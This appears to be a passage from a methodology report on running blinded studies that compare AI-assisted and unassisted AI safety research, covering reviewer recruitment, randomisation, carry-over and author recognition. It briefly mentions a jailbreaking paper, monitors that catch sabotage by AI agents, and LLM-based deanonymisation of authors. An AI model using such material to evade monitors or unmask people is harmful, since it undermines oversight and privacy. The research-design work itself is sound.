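Gaddipati and colleagues told the reviewers in *MLReplicate* that every paper was AI-generated, to prevent them from reading the papers too charitably. Each paper had three reviewers, most of them active researchers or faculty who had reviewed for top conferences. The set included no human papers, so the study can't show how many unsupported claims the same reviewers would have flagged in human work after a similar warning.

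Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used reviewers who knew the source of the work, but did so to get people who understood the research question in depth. They gave an AI agent the question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

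One question, which is relevant to safety, is whether a model's "persona", meaning stable traits that affect how it behaves, can be split into parts that developers measure and control by changing the model's weights. Some of the researchers behind this question work at the UK AI Security Institute. The other question is how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate because the data changed.

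The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors for experiments. They searched the literature, debugged their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with very little human help. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The original authors gave these scores:

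| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviews were unblinded, so the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they were coauthors of the study. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, had earlier taken a survey that asked how likely the agents were to succeed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

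The published review shows how a reviewer's own approach can influence their judgement. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the paper "basically misses the point of our paper". This may be a fair criticism of how the agent understood the question, or it may be how any researcher would react to someone else taking a different approach. We can't tell which from the scores.

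The specific criticisms are more reliable than the scores because other people can check them. The TabPFN agent tried several signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, which readers can confirm without knowing who wrote the paper. The Personas agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which is close to measuring what it had just trained the model to produce. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

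Reviews by a separate AI agent give some further support to the human experts' criticisms. During the project, this agent saw only the finished document and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. Its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than theirs. The difference could come from human prejudice against AI or from lenient AI reviewing. An external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance of early drafts. The same tool scored the medical papers, which is another reason to give those scores little weight.

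It is therefore reasonable to accept that the two papers were poor, but the scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are much weaker evidence of how poor. There was no human paper for comparison. A team of PhD students given six days to work on the same question might also have received a 2 from reviewers who had spent months on it.

Deep expertise helped the reviewers. Nguyen recognised that the detector in the TabPFN paper was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another, the kind of match that reviewers in the Stanford ideation study missed. Africa found one result from the Personas agent somewhat interesting. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Africa noted that this was unexpected, but he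 suspected that the agent's training set was too small to produce the effect anyway. A reviewer new to the topic might have praised the result or ignored it.

An organiser could keep this expertise and still blind the reviewers by having several human researchers work on the same unpublished question, some with AI and some without. The original authors would then score all the papers without being told which ones used AI. They might still favour their own approach, but this would affect both groups, and would distort the comparison only if AI made people more or less likely to take that approach.

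### Peer reviews judged blind

Peer reviews are expert writing with no single correct answer to grade against, and they take much less work to produce than papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 124 scholarly papers in social science and other fields. The papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The 134 human reviews were written between 2019 and 2026.

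The human reviewers were a strong baseline. Experts in each field chose them, and they were well paid and knew that good work could earn them more. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper. For the first, it received the anonymised manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, with no tools. For the second, it had web search and instructions written specially for it. The first review allows a closer comparison with the human reviews because the model and the human reviewers worked from nearly the same material. However, the human reviewers could also consult supplementary files, and the model may have been trained on later publications. King and Worthington tested for the effect of both differences.

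The main judge was GPT-5.5, made by a different company than the model that wrote the AI reviews. King and Worthington had it list the topics relevant to each paper before it saw the two reviews, to keep it from choosing criteria that suited one side. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs blind. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third that of the human reviews.

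Most of these judgements came from a language model. This is a serious weakness, because GPT-4.1's ratings showed an advantage for AI-supported student teams that human reviewers' ratings did not. To address it, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the model's judgements, and they checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The editors' verdicts are still more relevant to a study that relies on human experts.

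The comparison may also favour thorough reviews. The rapidPeer guidelines call for comprehensive comments, and a judge who goes through a list of topics will tend to prefer a review with something useful on each. An author may gain more, though, from one objection that refutes the main argument. King and Worthington did not measure how much the papers improved after revision, so they can't say which reviews helped authors most.

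Other comparisons of peer reviews are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles from the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They cite another on 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, in which two blinded editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. For a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 78 papers, expert scientists judged every review comment. GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat the best human reviewer's on 48.6% of the papers. These studies used different models, journals and human reviewers, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to progress in AI.

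The method applies to safety research better than the result does. A reviewer's claim about a manuscript is often easy to check against the text. But King and Worthington's count of incorrect claims, some of their best evidence, would be much harder to produce for a conceptual writeup about future models.

### Direct evidence on safety research

A brief search of recent preprints found no blinded comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted safety research. One may exist, but this report has no direct estimate of whether AI assistance raises or lowers expert ratings of such work.

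The closest study in subject matter is by Chen and colleagues, who tested AI agents that look for ways to reduce known alignment failures. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers could use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas, as long as the concept was their own. These ideas count as AI-assisted by the definitions used here, so the study compares AI-generated work with AI-assisted work and has no unassisted arm.

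The scores came from benchmarks, not an expert panel. The researchers also could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents could try many methods. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the exercise less as a contest than as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure and agents searching for methods. An organiser could still use their recruitment method, since it showed that a few dozen safety researchers with relevant publications will contribute ideas to such a study.

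The Personas paper is closer in another respect, because specialists reviewed a complete piece of safety-related research. However, it was a single AI-generated paper, and its reviewer knew that AI had generated it.

A third case is a paper by Zochi, a research system built by the company Intology. Intology reports that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, accepted the paper, which is about jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the conference's reviewers. The paper is therefore somewhat like AI-assisted work that passed peer review. But there was no matching paper by people working without AI, and readers can't infer from one acceptance how many attempts failed.

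There is a precedent outside safety research for including an AI-assisted arm. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance* (2024), Livaudais and Iourovitski set out to compare peer reviews by people, by AI tools and by the two together. They also examined whether reviewers could tell the three apart, and whether knowing about AI help changed their opinion of a review. A safety study could use the same design with research writeups, though each one would take days to produce.

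## Producing assisted and unassisted outputs that can be compared

A study of AI assistance needs two sets of outputs whose authors differed only in whether they could use AI. The best-documented method for producing them comes from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task.

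Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tools date from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current systems, but the programmers' misjudgement is a good reason not to rely on researchers' own impressions of how much AI helped them.

### Questions, time and tools

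Organisers should fix the research questions before assigning anyone to work with or without AI. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance so that AI could not change what counted as a task, for example by leading people to split one job into several. They also asked the programmers to forecast, before each task was randomly assigned, how long it would take with and without AI, and used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty. Safety researchers could rate how hard and how familiar a question looks before they learn whether they will work with AI.

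A suitable question has several defensible answers, fits the time available and has no published solution that a model could find or have memorized. It should also suit the researcher. In their study of alignment agents, Chen and colleagues let each participant choose the alignment failure they felt most confident about. In a study with two arms, researchers should name their topics before the arms are assigned, because those who expect to work without AI may otherwise pick easier ones.

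The time limit should count the researcher's own hours, with separate caps on calendar time and AI spending. METR (2026) found in a follow-up study that some programmers struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. An agent left running overnight can also do a lot of work that isn't counted in the researcher's hours. Organisers may want to allow overnight runs, since researchers use them in ordinary work, but they should record them.

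Everyone in the assisted arm should have the same model version and the same budget. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run studies of AI's effect on human performance. One had noticed that nominally the same model had begun refusing many more requests. Participants' skill with AI also varies. Only 44% of the programmers in METR's study had previously used the main AI code editor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, suggests training both arms in AI tools. Training everyone before random assignment prevents the training from differing between the arms.

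The unassisted arm needs an equally exact definition. Becker and colleagues barred code completion based on language models but allowed search engines, even though these sometimes use AI. That exception matters more now that many search engines show AI-written summaries, so organisers should supply a search engine without them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that both arms use the same interface, apart from the AI features. Interpretability work needs a further rule because the researchers are studying a language model. Unassisted researchers must be allowed to run that model on test inputs, but not to ask it or any other model to explain the results.

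### One arm or both for each researcher

An organiser can assign each researcher to either the assisted or the unassisted arm, or have everyone answer one question with AI and another without. Suppose AI would raise a strong researcher's score from 7.5 to 8.0 and a weaker researcher's from 5.0 to 5.5. If the strong researcher is assigned to the unassisted arm and the weaker one to the assisted arm, the scores are 7.5 and 5.5, and AI appears to lower quality by two points. If both work in both arms, each researcher's assisted score is compared with their own unassisted score, so the difference in skill cancels out.

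A researcher who works in both arms needs a different question in each, since someone who has already answered a question will do much better the second time. The questions may differ in difficulty, so each should be used equally often with and without AI. Half of the researchers should start with AI and half without, because people may improve with practice or get tired.

Carry-over is harder to deal with. A researcher who starts with AI might learn from it to test every argument against three standard objections, and then do the same unaided. Her unassisted score would rise, and the measured benefit of AI would shrink. A break between the sessions doesn't help much, because people remember good methods. Organisers can compare the unassisted outputs of researchers who used AI first with those of researchers who used it second, but in a small study this check will detect only large effects.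 Choosing questions different enough that the content of one answer is useless for the other also helps.

If each researcher works in only one arm, carry-over disappears, but differences in skill remain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises measuring expertise and skill with AI beforehand and randomising within groups of similar people. This works well with hundreds of participants but less well with twenty, who still differ in ways that no questionnaire captures. Few safety researchers can spare several days for a study, so it is usually better to have each one work in both arms, unless the project is so long that nobody would do two.

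### Recording what the AI did

Organisers need a record of how much each assisted researcher relied on AI, and for what. Becker and colleagues collected screen recordings and labelled 143 hours of them, at a resolution of about ten seconds, to see how programmers spent their time. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study of five people reproducing the results of 20 papers. The researchers logged the commands typed in both manual and AI-assisted sessions, and published the logs for others to check because the participants were also coauthors and knew which result would look good.

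For a conceptual writeup, the chat history should show where the central claim came from, which objections the AI raised, and how many suggestions the author rejected. Logs of the unassisted arm are just as useful because they show whether people followed the rules and how long they worked. Reviewers must not see the chat history or the logs until they have finished scoring.

### Separating help with research from help with prose

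An assisted writeup may score higher because the research is better or only because the writing is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length. An organiser can measure the two effects separately with a four-cell design that varies whether the researcher may use AI for the research and whether the researcher or a model writes the final text.

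Each researcher works with or without AI until a set hour, then hands in notes that list the claims, the steps of the argument, the evidence and the objections considered. The researcher then writes the final text from these notes without AI, or a model writes it under instructions to add nothing. The researcher checks the model's version for errors but may not add new arguments. Average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

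| | Researcher writes the text | Model writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Research without AI | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Research with AI | 6.2 | 6.8 |

Only the top-left cell is fully unassisted. The score rises by 0.8 points from that cell to the bottom-right one, where AI is used for both the research and the writing. Using AI for the research adds 0.2 points when the researcher writes the text and 0.3 when the model does, an average of 0.25. Having the model write adds 0.5 points to research done without AI and 0.6 to research done with it, an average of 0.55. The two averages always add up to the total gain, so about two-thirds of it came from having the model write. A study with only the two corner cells could not have separated this effect from that of using AI for the research.

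The benefit of AI research also differs slightly between the columns (0.2 and 0.3). Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. The same guidelines estimate that testing for an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing for an average effect. A small study should therefore aim to estimate the two averages and treat any interaction it finds as tentative.

Organisers can get more data from each researcher by producing the assisted and unassisted versions from the same notes. The research behind the two versions is then identical, so any difference in their scores must come from the writing or from the reviewers. No reviewer should read both versions, because the resemblance would reveal the study's design.

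Research and writing can't be fully separated because people often find holes in an argument while writing it up. Fixing a hole at that stage is still research, but the improvement counts as an effect of the writing in this design. Organisers may rewrite all outputs into one style anyway, to hide which ones were AI-assisted. This removes much of the difference in prose but doesn't measure how much that difference affected reviewers' ratings.

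### Unequal effort, selection and dropout

Each researcher in both arms should submit one output. An assisted researcher may ask a model for ten drafts and pick the best within the allotted hours, because that is part of what AI assistance offers. But it would be unfair for the organisers to collect ten assisted drafts and send reviewers only the best.

Low effort in the unassisted arm can also make AI look better than it is. The human writers in the Stanford ideation study said the ideas they submitted were close to the median of what they usually produced. In the study of alignment agents, Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, tracked their time and had a second expert check every submission. Effort may also differ between the arms because people assigned to work without AI can feel they were given the duller task. A separate bonus for the best outputs in each arm would give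 them the same chance of winning as participants who use AI.

Dropout can change a result even if nobody does better or worse work. Suppose five unassisted researchers would score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, an average of 6.0. If the one who would have scored 4 drops out, the average rises to 6.5. An assisted researcher in the same trouble might use the model to finish the piece and then submit it, which would keep weak work in the study and lower the assisted average. Organisers can limit this problem by collecting everyone's work at the deadline, finished or not, and having reviewers score it.

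### Thirty human ideas against the best of 150

Such asymmetries added up in Chen and colleagues' study. The 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to specify each of their 30 training methods, which the organisers then carried out. The AI agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training a model with each one, seeing its score and trying again. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven alignment failures that the human ideas covered, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

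Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. They also point out that each figure for the agents is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of many tends to overstate how good the method is.

The side with more attempts can lead by chance alone. Suppose that every method, human or AI, were equally good, and that scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point. With about four human ideas per failure, the best human score would average about 1.0 point above the true value. The best of 150 AI scores would average about 2.6 points above it, so the agents would lead by 1.6 points without having a better method. Their real lead was not all luck, since their top methods also beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark. That result shows that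 the methods work, but it doesn't measure how far ahead of the human ideas they were.

The scoring rule particularly disadvantaged ideas that nobody could revise. It combined several benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them without damaging the model's general abilities. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero. An agent that scored zero could fix the problem and try again, but a researcher whose idea had the same problem never found out.

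The study also doesn't show which ideas blind reviewers would have preferred, because it scored them with benchmarks. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of scored attempts, then test each side's final choice on new data.

### Secret AI use in the unassisted arm

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating in AI studies than in drug trials, because patients in a control group usually can't get the drug, while anybody with a browser can use AI. If AI raises scores by 0.8 points and two of ten unassisted researchers secretly use it with full benefit, the measured difference falls to 0.64 points. AI can also influence the unassisted group indirectly if an assisted researcher shares a good objection from the AI with someone in that group,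 which is a real risk in a field where many people share offices.

Checking the finished work is not enough to establish that it was done without AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked directly observed AI use to participants' submissions in online studies. AI use was rare, but researchers routinely approved AI-assisted submissions, even in studies where they had prohibited AI. The tasks were unlike a two-day research project, so the low rate may not apply to one, but nothing suggests that prohibited AI use would be easier to spot in a polished safety writeup.

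The practitioners recommended supplying restricted laptops, blocking AI sites, monitoring use and scheduling the arms at different times. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which people can admit to using AI without penalty. The main analysis should keep everyone in the arm they were assigned to, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises. Those who admit to using AI may be the people who found the question hardest, so dropping them could make the unassisted arm look too strong. Researchers should instead use the admissions to estimate how much AI use in that arm diluted the result.

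### Researchers who refuse to work without AI

METR ran into a different problem when it repeated its developer study from August 2025. Many people declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. The new study had 57 programmers, ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

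The results suggested a speedup but were very uncertain. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones for which AI was expected to help most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the effect and is changing the design.

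One option METR lists is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each programmer uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects more people to refuse and the estimates to be less precise. It also suggests setting fixed tasks, and running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

Fixed tasks and short sessions suit a safety study well. The organisers choose the questions, so researchers can't hold any back, and giving up AI for two days is easier than giving it up for half of one's work over several months. Everyone should agree to work under either condition before being randomly assigned to one. Some will still decline, and the organisers should report how many did and how heavily they use AI, because the result will apply only to people willing to work without it.

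If too few participants agree to work without AI, the study may have to drop the unassisted arm. Two online posts, *Cyborg evals* and *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, propose comparing people who use the current model with people who use its successor. Nobody then has to give up AI, and signs of AI use in the text no longer reveal which arm an output came from. But such a study measures what the newer model adds, not whether AI assistance helps at all, and the difference between the arms may be small enough to require many more participants.

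### Two suitable tasks

For conceptual work, the earlier question would do: whether a model's trained honesty carries over to answers that people cannot check. Each researcher gets 16 hours over two days and submits:

- an argument of at most 2,000 words that reaches a definite conclusion
- a numbered list of the premises it depends on
- the strongest objection, with a reply
- one observation that would change the author's mind
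- the closest earlier arguments, and what is different about this one

Reviewers can use the list of premises to point to the exact step they reject. Researchers who work in both arms could take a second question of similar scope, such as when a monitoring system that catches sabotage by today's AI agents should be trusted with more capable ones.

For interpretability, the organisers could choose a small open-weight model and a behaviour that nobody has explained in print. For example, when a prompt mixes two languages, which parts of the model determine the language of the answer? Each researcher gets 24 hours over three days, the same starter code and the same computing budget. The deliverables are:

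- a prediction, filed before the main experiment, of what will happen when the researcher disables or alters the parts in question
- a four-page report of the result, including how often those parts behave as claimed
- a test of one rival explanation
- results on a set of new prompts that the organisers release three hours before the deadline
- code, with instructions, that reproduces the main figure in under half an hour

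Filing the prediction early follows Chen and colleagues' study, which required each agent to describe its method in a document it could not change after seeing the results. Reporting how often the parts behave as claimed guards against labels that fit only some of the time, like the "previous-token head" described earlier.

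## Choosing and assigning the reviewers

Reviewers need different skills and knowledge for conceptual writeups than for interpretability reports. For the writeup on trained honesty, a reviewer has to check each numbered premise and decide whether the reply to the strongest objection works. She also has to know the earlier arguments on the question, or she may mistake an old argument in new vocabulary for an original one.

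The reviewer of the report on mixed-language prompts has to judge whether the experiments support the explanation. Suppose the author disables one component, the model starts answering in the wrong language, and the author concludes that this component selects the language. The reviewer should ask whether disabling some other component would have had the same effect. She also has to read the code, because the text may describe a test on new prompts while the code reuses the prompts the author used to pick the component.

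### Entry criteria and a screening task

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* required reviewers to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. All 79 had at least two papers, and 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals, but they still agreed little. The Stanford team repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked how often the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst quarters. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, 66% for NeurIPS 2021 and 72% for a set of ICLR 2024 submissions. The team attributes the low agreement to ideas being harder to judge without results, and conceptual writeups are also harder to judge. Reviewers therefore need good credentials, but credentials alone will not make them agree.

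A publication threshold would also exclude some of the right people. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an account of how an alignment conference set up its own peer review, notes that much conceptual alignment work still appears on online forums or in informal discussion. Workable criteria might be:

- for conceptual writeups, two substantial pieces of conceptual work in any public venue, at least one of them on a neighbouring question
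- for interpretability reports, one paper or public code project in which the reviewer altered a model's internals and measured the effect
- for both, three earlier reviews or detailed public critiques that the organisers can read

A paid screening task of about 45 minutes can then check the skills directly. For conceptual work, the candidate reads two 400-word arguments. The first supports a conclusion she is known to accept but contains an error the organisers planted. The second is sound, as far as the organisers can tell, but supports a conclusion she rejects. She passes if she finds the error in the first and does not invent one in the second. She also names the closest earlier argument she knows for each. For interpretability, she reads a one-page report with 60 lines of code and must find where the code does not do what the report claims.

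Organisers should first try the screening task on a few acknowledged experts, and if the experts fail it, the task is bad. Candidates should do the task on a video call, because otherwise they could probably use a language model to pass it.

### How often reviewers recognise authors

Technical AI safety is a small field, probably with hundreds or low thousands of full-time researchers, and far fewer work on any one question. Many have read one another's drafts and argued online, so a reviewer may recognize an output's author after a page.

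Researchers in other parts of computer science have measured how often reviewers can tell who wrote an anonymized paper. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three conferences on software engineering and programming languages to name an author of each paper if they thought they could.

| | ASE 2016 | OOPSLA 2016 | PLDI 2016 |
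|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that named an author correctly | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Reviews with a guess that got an author right | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Papers on which at least one reviewer was right | 25% | 50% | 44% |

Le Goues and colleagues call anonymisation fairly effective because most reviews contained no correct guess of an author. But every paper had at least three reviewers, so at two of the conferences about half the papers had a reviewer who could name an author. The true figures may be higher because guessing was optional and some reviewers may not have reported an author they recognised.

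At ASE, reviewers said they had guessed the author from the paper's topic in 75 cases and from a reference to earlier work, data or code in 31. In 21 cases, the reviewer had seen a draft before. A study with set questions largely removes the topic as a clue, since several people write on the same one, though the position an author takes may still identify her.

Reviewers in theoretical computer science reported recognising authors more often. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, analysed 451 reviews from a conference that hid authors' names until reviewers had submitted their reviews. Reviewers said they knew who the authors were in 110 cases (24%), had a reasonable guess in 87 (19%) and had no idea in 254 (56%), but nobody checked whether they were right.

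In an anonymous survey by Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), 36% of respondents from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and 42% from EC, a much smaller conference on economics and computation, admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers responded, compared with 51% of EC's. Researchers at EC were also more likely to have already come across a relevant preprint (20.5% compared with 8.4%), which Rastogi and colleagues think may be because their community is more tight-knit. The alignment research community is probably more like EC's.

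Organisers can prevent this kind of recognition by keeping every output offline until the reviews are in. This rules out running the study through the Alignment Journal, a new journal for alignment research that requires a public preprint under the authors' names.

Language models make it easier to guess who wrote an output. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, the title and abstract of a paper and five candidate authors from the same field. The model ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, and twenty graduate researchers did so in 11%. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time, so the model clearly did better than chance, but the human figure is a poor baseline. Safety researchers have often published years of forum posts that a model could compare with an output. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues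 (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, report that an AI agent with internet access identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision.

### Why a recognised author can reveal the arm

In a comparison of AI-generated and human papers, a reviewer who recognises the author knows that the paper belongs to the human arm. In a study of AI assistance with random assignment, recognising the author does not by itself reveal the arm, because both arms have human authors.

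But a reviewer who knows how an author writes and argues can compare the output with the author's usual work. If a researcher known for blunt, rambling posts submits smooth prose, the reviewer will suspect AI assistance. A reviewer who is a colleague may also have heard the author complain about working without AI for two days. If each researcher works in both arms, a reviewer who receives both outputs from the same researcher can work out that one was assisted and only has to decide which.

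After submitting their scores, reviewers should therefore say whether they know the author, have a guess or have no idea, the options used at Shah's conference. Those who know or have a guess should also name the author, so that the organisers can check. Committee members told Le Goues and colleagues that they had been sure who wrote a paper but turned out to be wrong. A wrong guess can still bias a score, but the reviewer can't reliably infer the arm from it.

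### Specialists, generalists and people with a stake

The reviewers who know most about a question are the most likely to recognise the author. At PLDI, self-described experts guessed the author in 34% of their reviews and were right in 74% of those, so they guessed correctly in about 25% of reviews. Informed outsiders did so in about 10%. Shah cites a study of seven biomedical journals in which hiding the authors' identities also worked less well with more experienced reviewers.

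Generalists have the opposite weakness. A philosopher who has never worked on alignment can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a machine learning researcher from another area can spot a missing control experiment, but neither is likely to know that somebody made the same argument in a 2019 forum post or that somebody else refuted it. The organisers of the first ILIAD proceedings assigned each submitter two papers at random, and they list among the experiment's failures that people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

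Organisers should assign each output at least one specialist and one generalist, and report their scores separately. If generalists prefer the assisted outputs and specialists do not, AI may have made familiar arguments look new. The difference could also come from specialists recognising authors, so the organisers can check whether it remains when they exclude the reviews in which a specialist recognised an author.

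Many specialists also have a stake in the question, as did the researchers who reviewed AI-written papers on their own research problems. An output may attack or build on a reviewer's best-known argument. Excluding all such reviewers could leave nobody who knows the literature, so organisers should record these stakes and pair each of these reviewers with an independent one. An employee of the company that makes the AI system under test has a commercial reason to want one arm to win, but organisers can usually find someone else to take her place.

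The study's participants make poor reviewers. Someone who spent two days asking a model about trained honesty knows which objections the model tends to raise, and would recognise them in other people's assisted outputs. If there is a bonus for the best output, participants would also be scoring their competitors. They should review only if the organisers can't find enough other people, and only outputs on a question they did not work on.

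Recruitment can follow the Alignment Journal's plans, except that people should volunteer for the study as a whole and let the organisers choose what they read. The journal intends to let researchers nominate themselves to review a particular paper, because interested reviewers read carefully. In a study, those who ask for a particular output may have the strongest views on it. The journal expects to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and plans to offer a donation to charity instead for those who can't accept payment, such as some government employees and foreign students.

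### Schools of thought

Alignment experts disagree about which problems matter, and this affects how they judge each other's work. *Proceedings of ILIAD* describes a split in which some academics find alignment research sloppy and prone to reinventing old ideas, while some alignment researchers think academics work slowly and incrementally and are unwilling to face the hard problems. Theorists and experimenters differ too. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a discussion by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind of how theorists could make their work more useful to empirical researchers.

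The Alignment Journal has adopted one position in this dispute as a rule. It declines without review any interpretability paper that reports what the researchers found in a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The four-page report on mixed-language prompts would probably be declined under this rule, however good the experiments were, though many interpretability researchers would consider it good work.

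Such preferences can bias the comparison, even when the same reviewers score both arms, if AI changes which positions people take. Suppose that 70% of assisted writeups and 50% of unassisted ones argue that experiments on today's models are a good guide to future ones. Reviewers who share this view and reviewers from the opposing school both give 7 to writeups they agree with and 5 to the rest. A panel drawn entirely from the first school would give the assisted arm an average of 6.4 and the unassisted arm 6.0. A panel from the opposing school would give 5.6 and 6.0. If every output has one reviewer from each school, both arms average 6.0, which is correct because the writeups differ only in the side they take.

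Organisers can ask candidates a few questions before the study to identify their school of thought, since an employer's name is a poor guide to it. They might ask how much we can learn from today's models about much more capable ones, and whether the candidate would fund a mathematical theory of agency or a better monitoring system. Organisers can then sort reviewers into two or three groups for each research question. They should report results by group, because a benefit that only one group sees is a weaker finding than one that all of them see.

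### Assigning the outputs

The organisers first have to find conflicts of interest without telling reviewers who took part. The chair of PLDI 2016 emailed each committee member a list of authors who might have a conflict with them, mixed with randomly chosen people, and asked which were real conflicts. A safety study can do the same with the names of all its participants and at least as many outsiders. Conflicts should include recent co-authors, supervisors, students, close friends and members of the same team. The Stanford study did not assign reviewers any work by writers from their own institution, which is safer but may rule out too many people when a few organisations employ much of the field.

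The assignment itself should follow these rules:

- Every reviewer gets the same number of outputs from each arm, so that a harsh reviewer lowers both averages equally.
- Every output goes to reviewers from at least two schools.
- No reviewer gets two versions of one output, or two outputs by the same author.
- Each reviewer reads her outputs in a random order, because standards drift as people get tired or see more examples.

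The following assignment satisfies these rules for four researchers who each answered one question with AI and another without. Reviewers 1 and 2 belong to one school, and reviewers 3 and 4 to another.

| | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Researcher D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Question 1, assisted | Question 1, unassisted | Question 2, unassisted | Question 2, assisted |
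| Reviewer 2 | Question 2, unassisted | Question 2, assisted | Question 1, assisted | Question 1, unassisted |
| Reviewer 3 | Question 1, assisted | Question 2, assisted | Question 2, unassisted | Question 1, unassisted |
| Reviewer 4 | Question 2, unassisted | Question 1, unassisted | Question 1, assisted | Question 2, assisted |

Each reviewer reads one assisted and one unassisted answer to each question, so an easy question can't favour either arm. Each of the eight outputs gets one review from each school. The table is too small for a real study. Every reviewer in it reads something by every researcher, so a single conflict of interest would disqualify a reviewer. If there are more researchers than each reviewer can read, the organisers can assign each reviewer only to researchers with whom she has no conflict.

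Reviewers should not know that half of the outputs they review are AI-assisted. A reviewer who knows this and feels sure about three of four outputs can deduce whether the fourth was assisted.

Before the real reviews begin, all reviewers should score the same two or three outputs from outside the study, such as pilot writeups on another question, then compare scores and discuss what they meant by them. The ILIAD organisers found it harder than they had expected to achieve a consistent standard, and this is an easy way to discover that one reviewer's 5 is another's 7. The discussion should settle how to use the scale, without trying to resolve disagreements about alignment.

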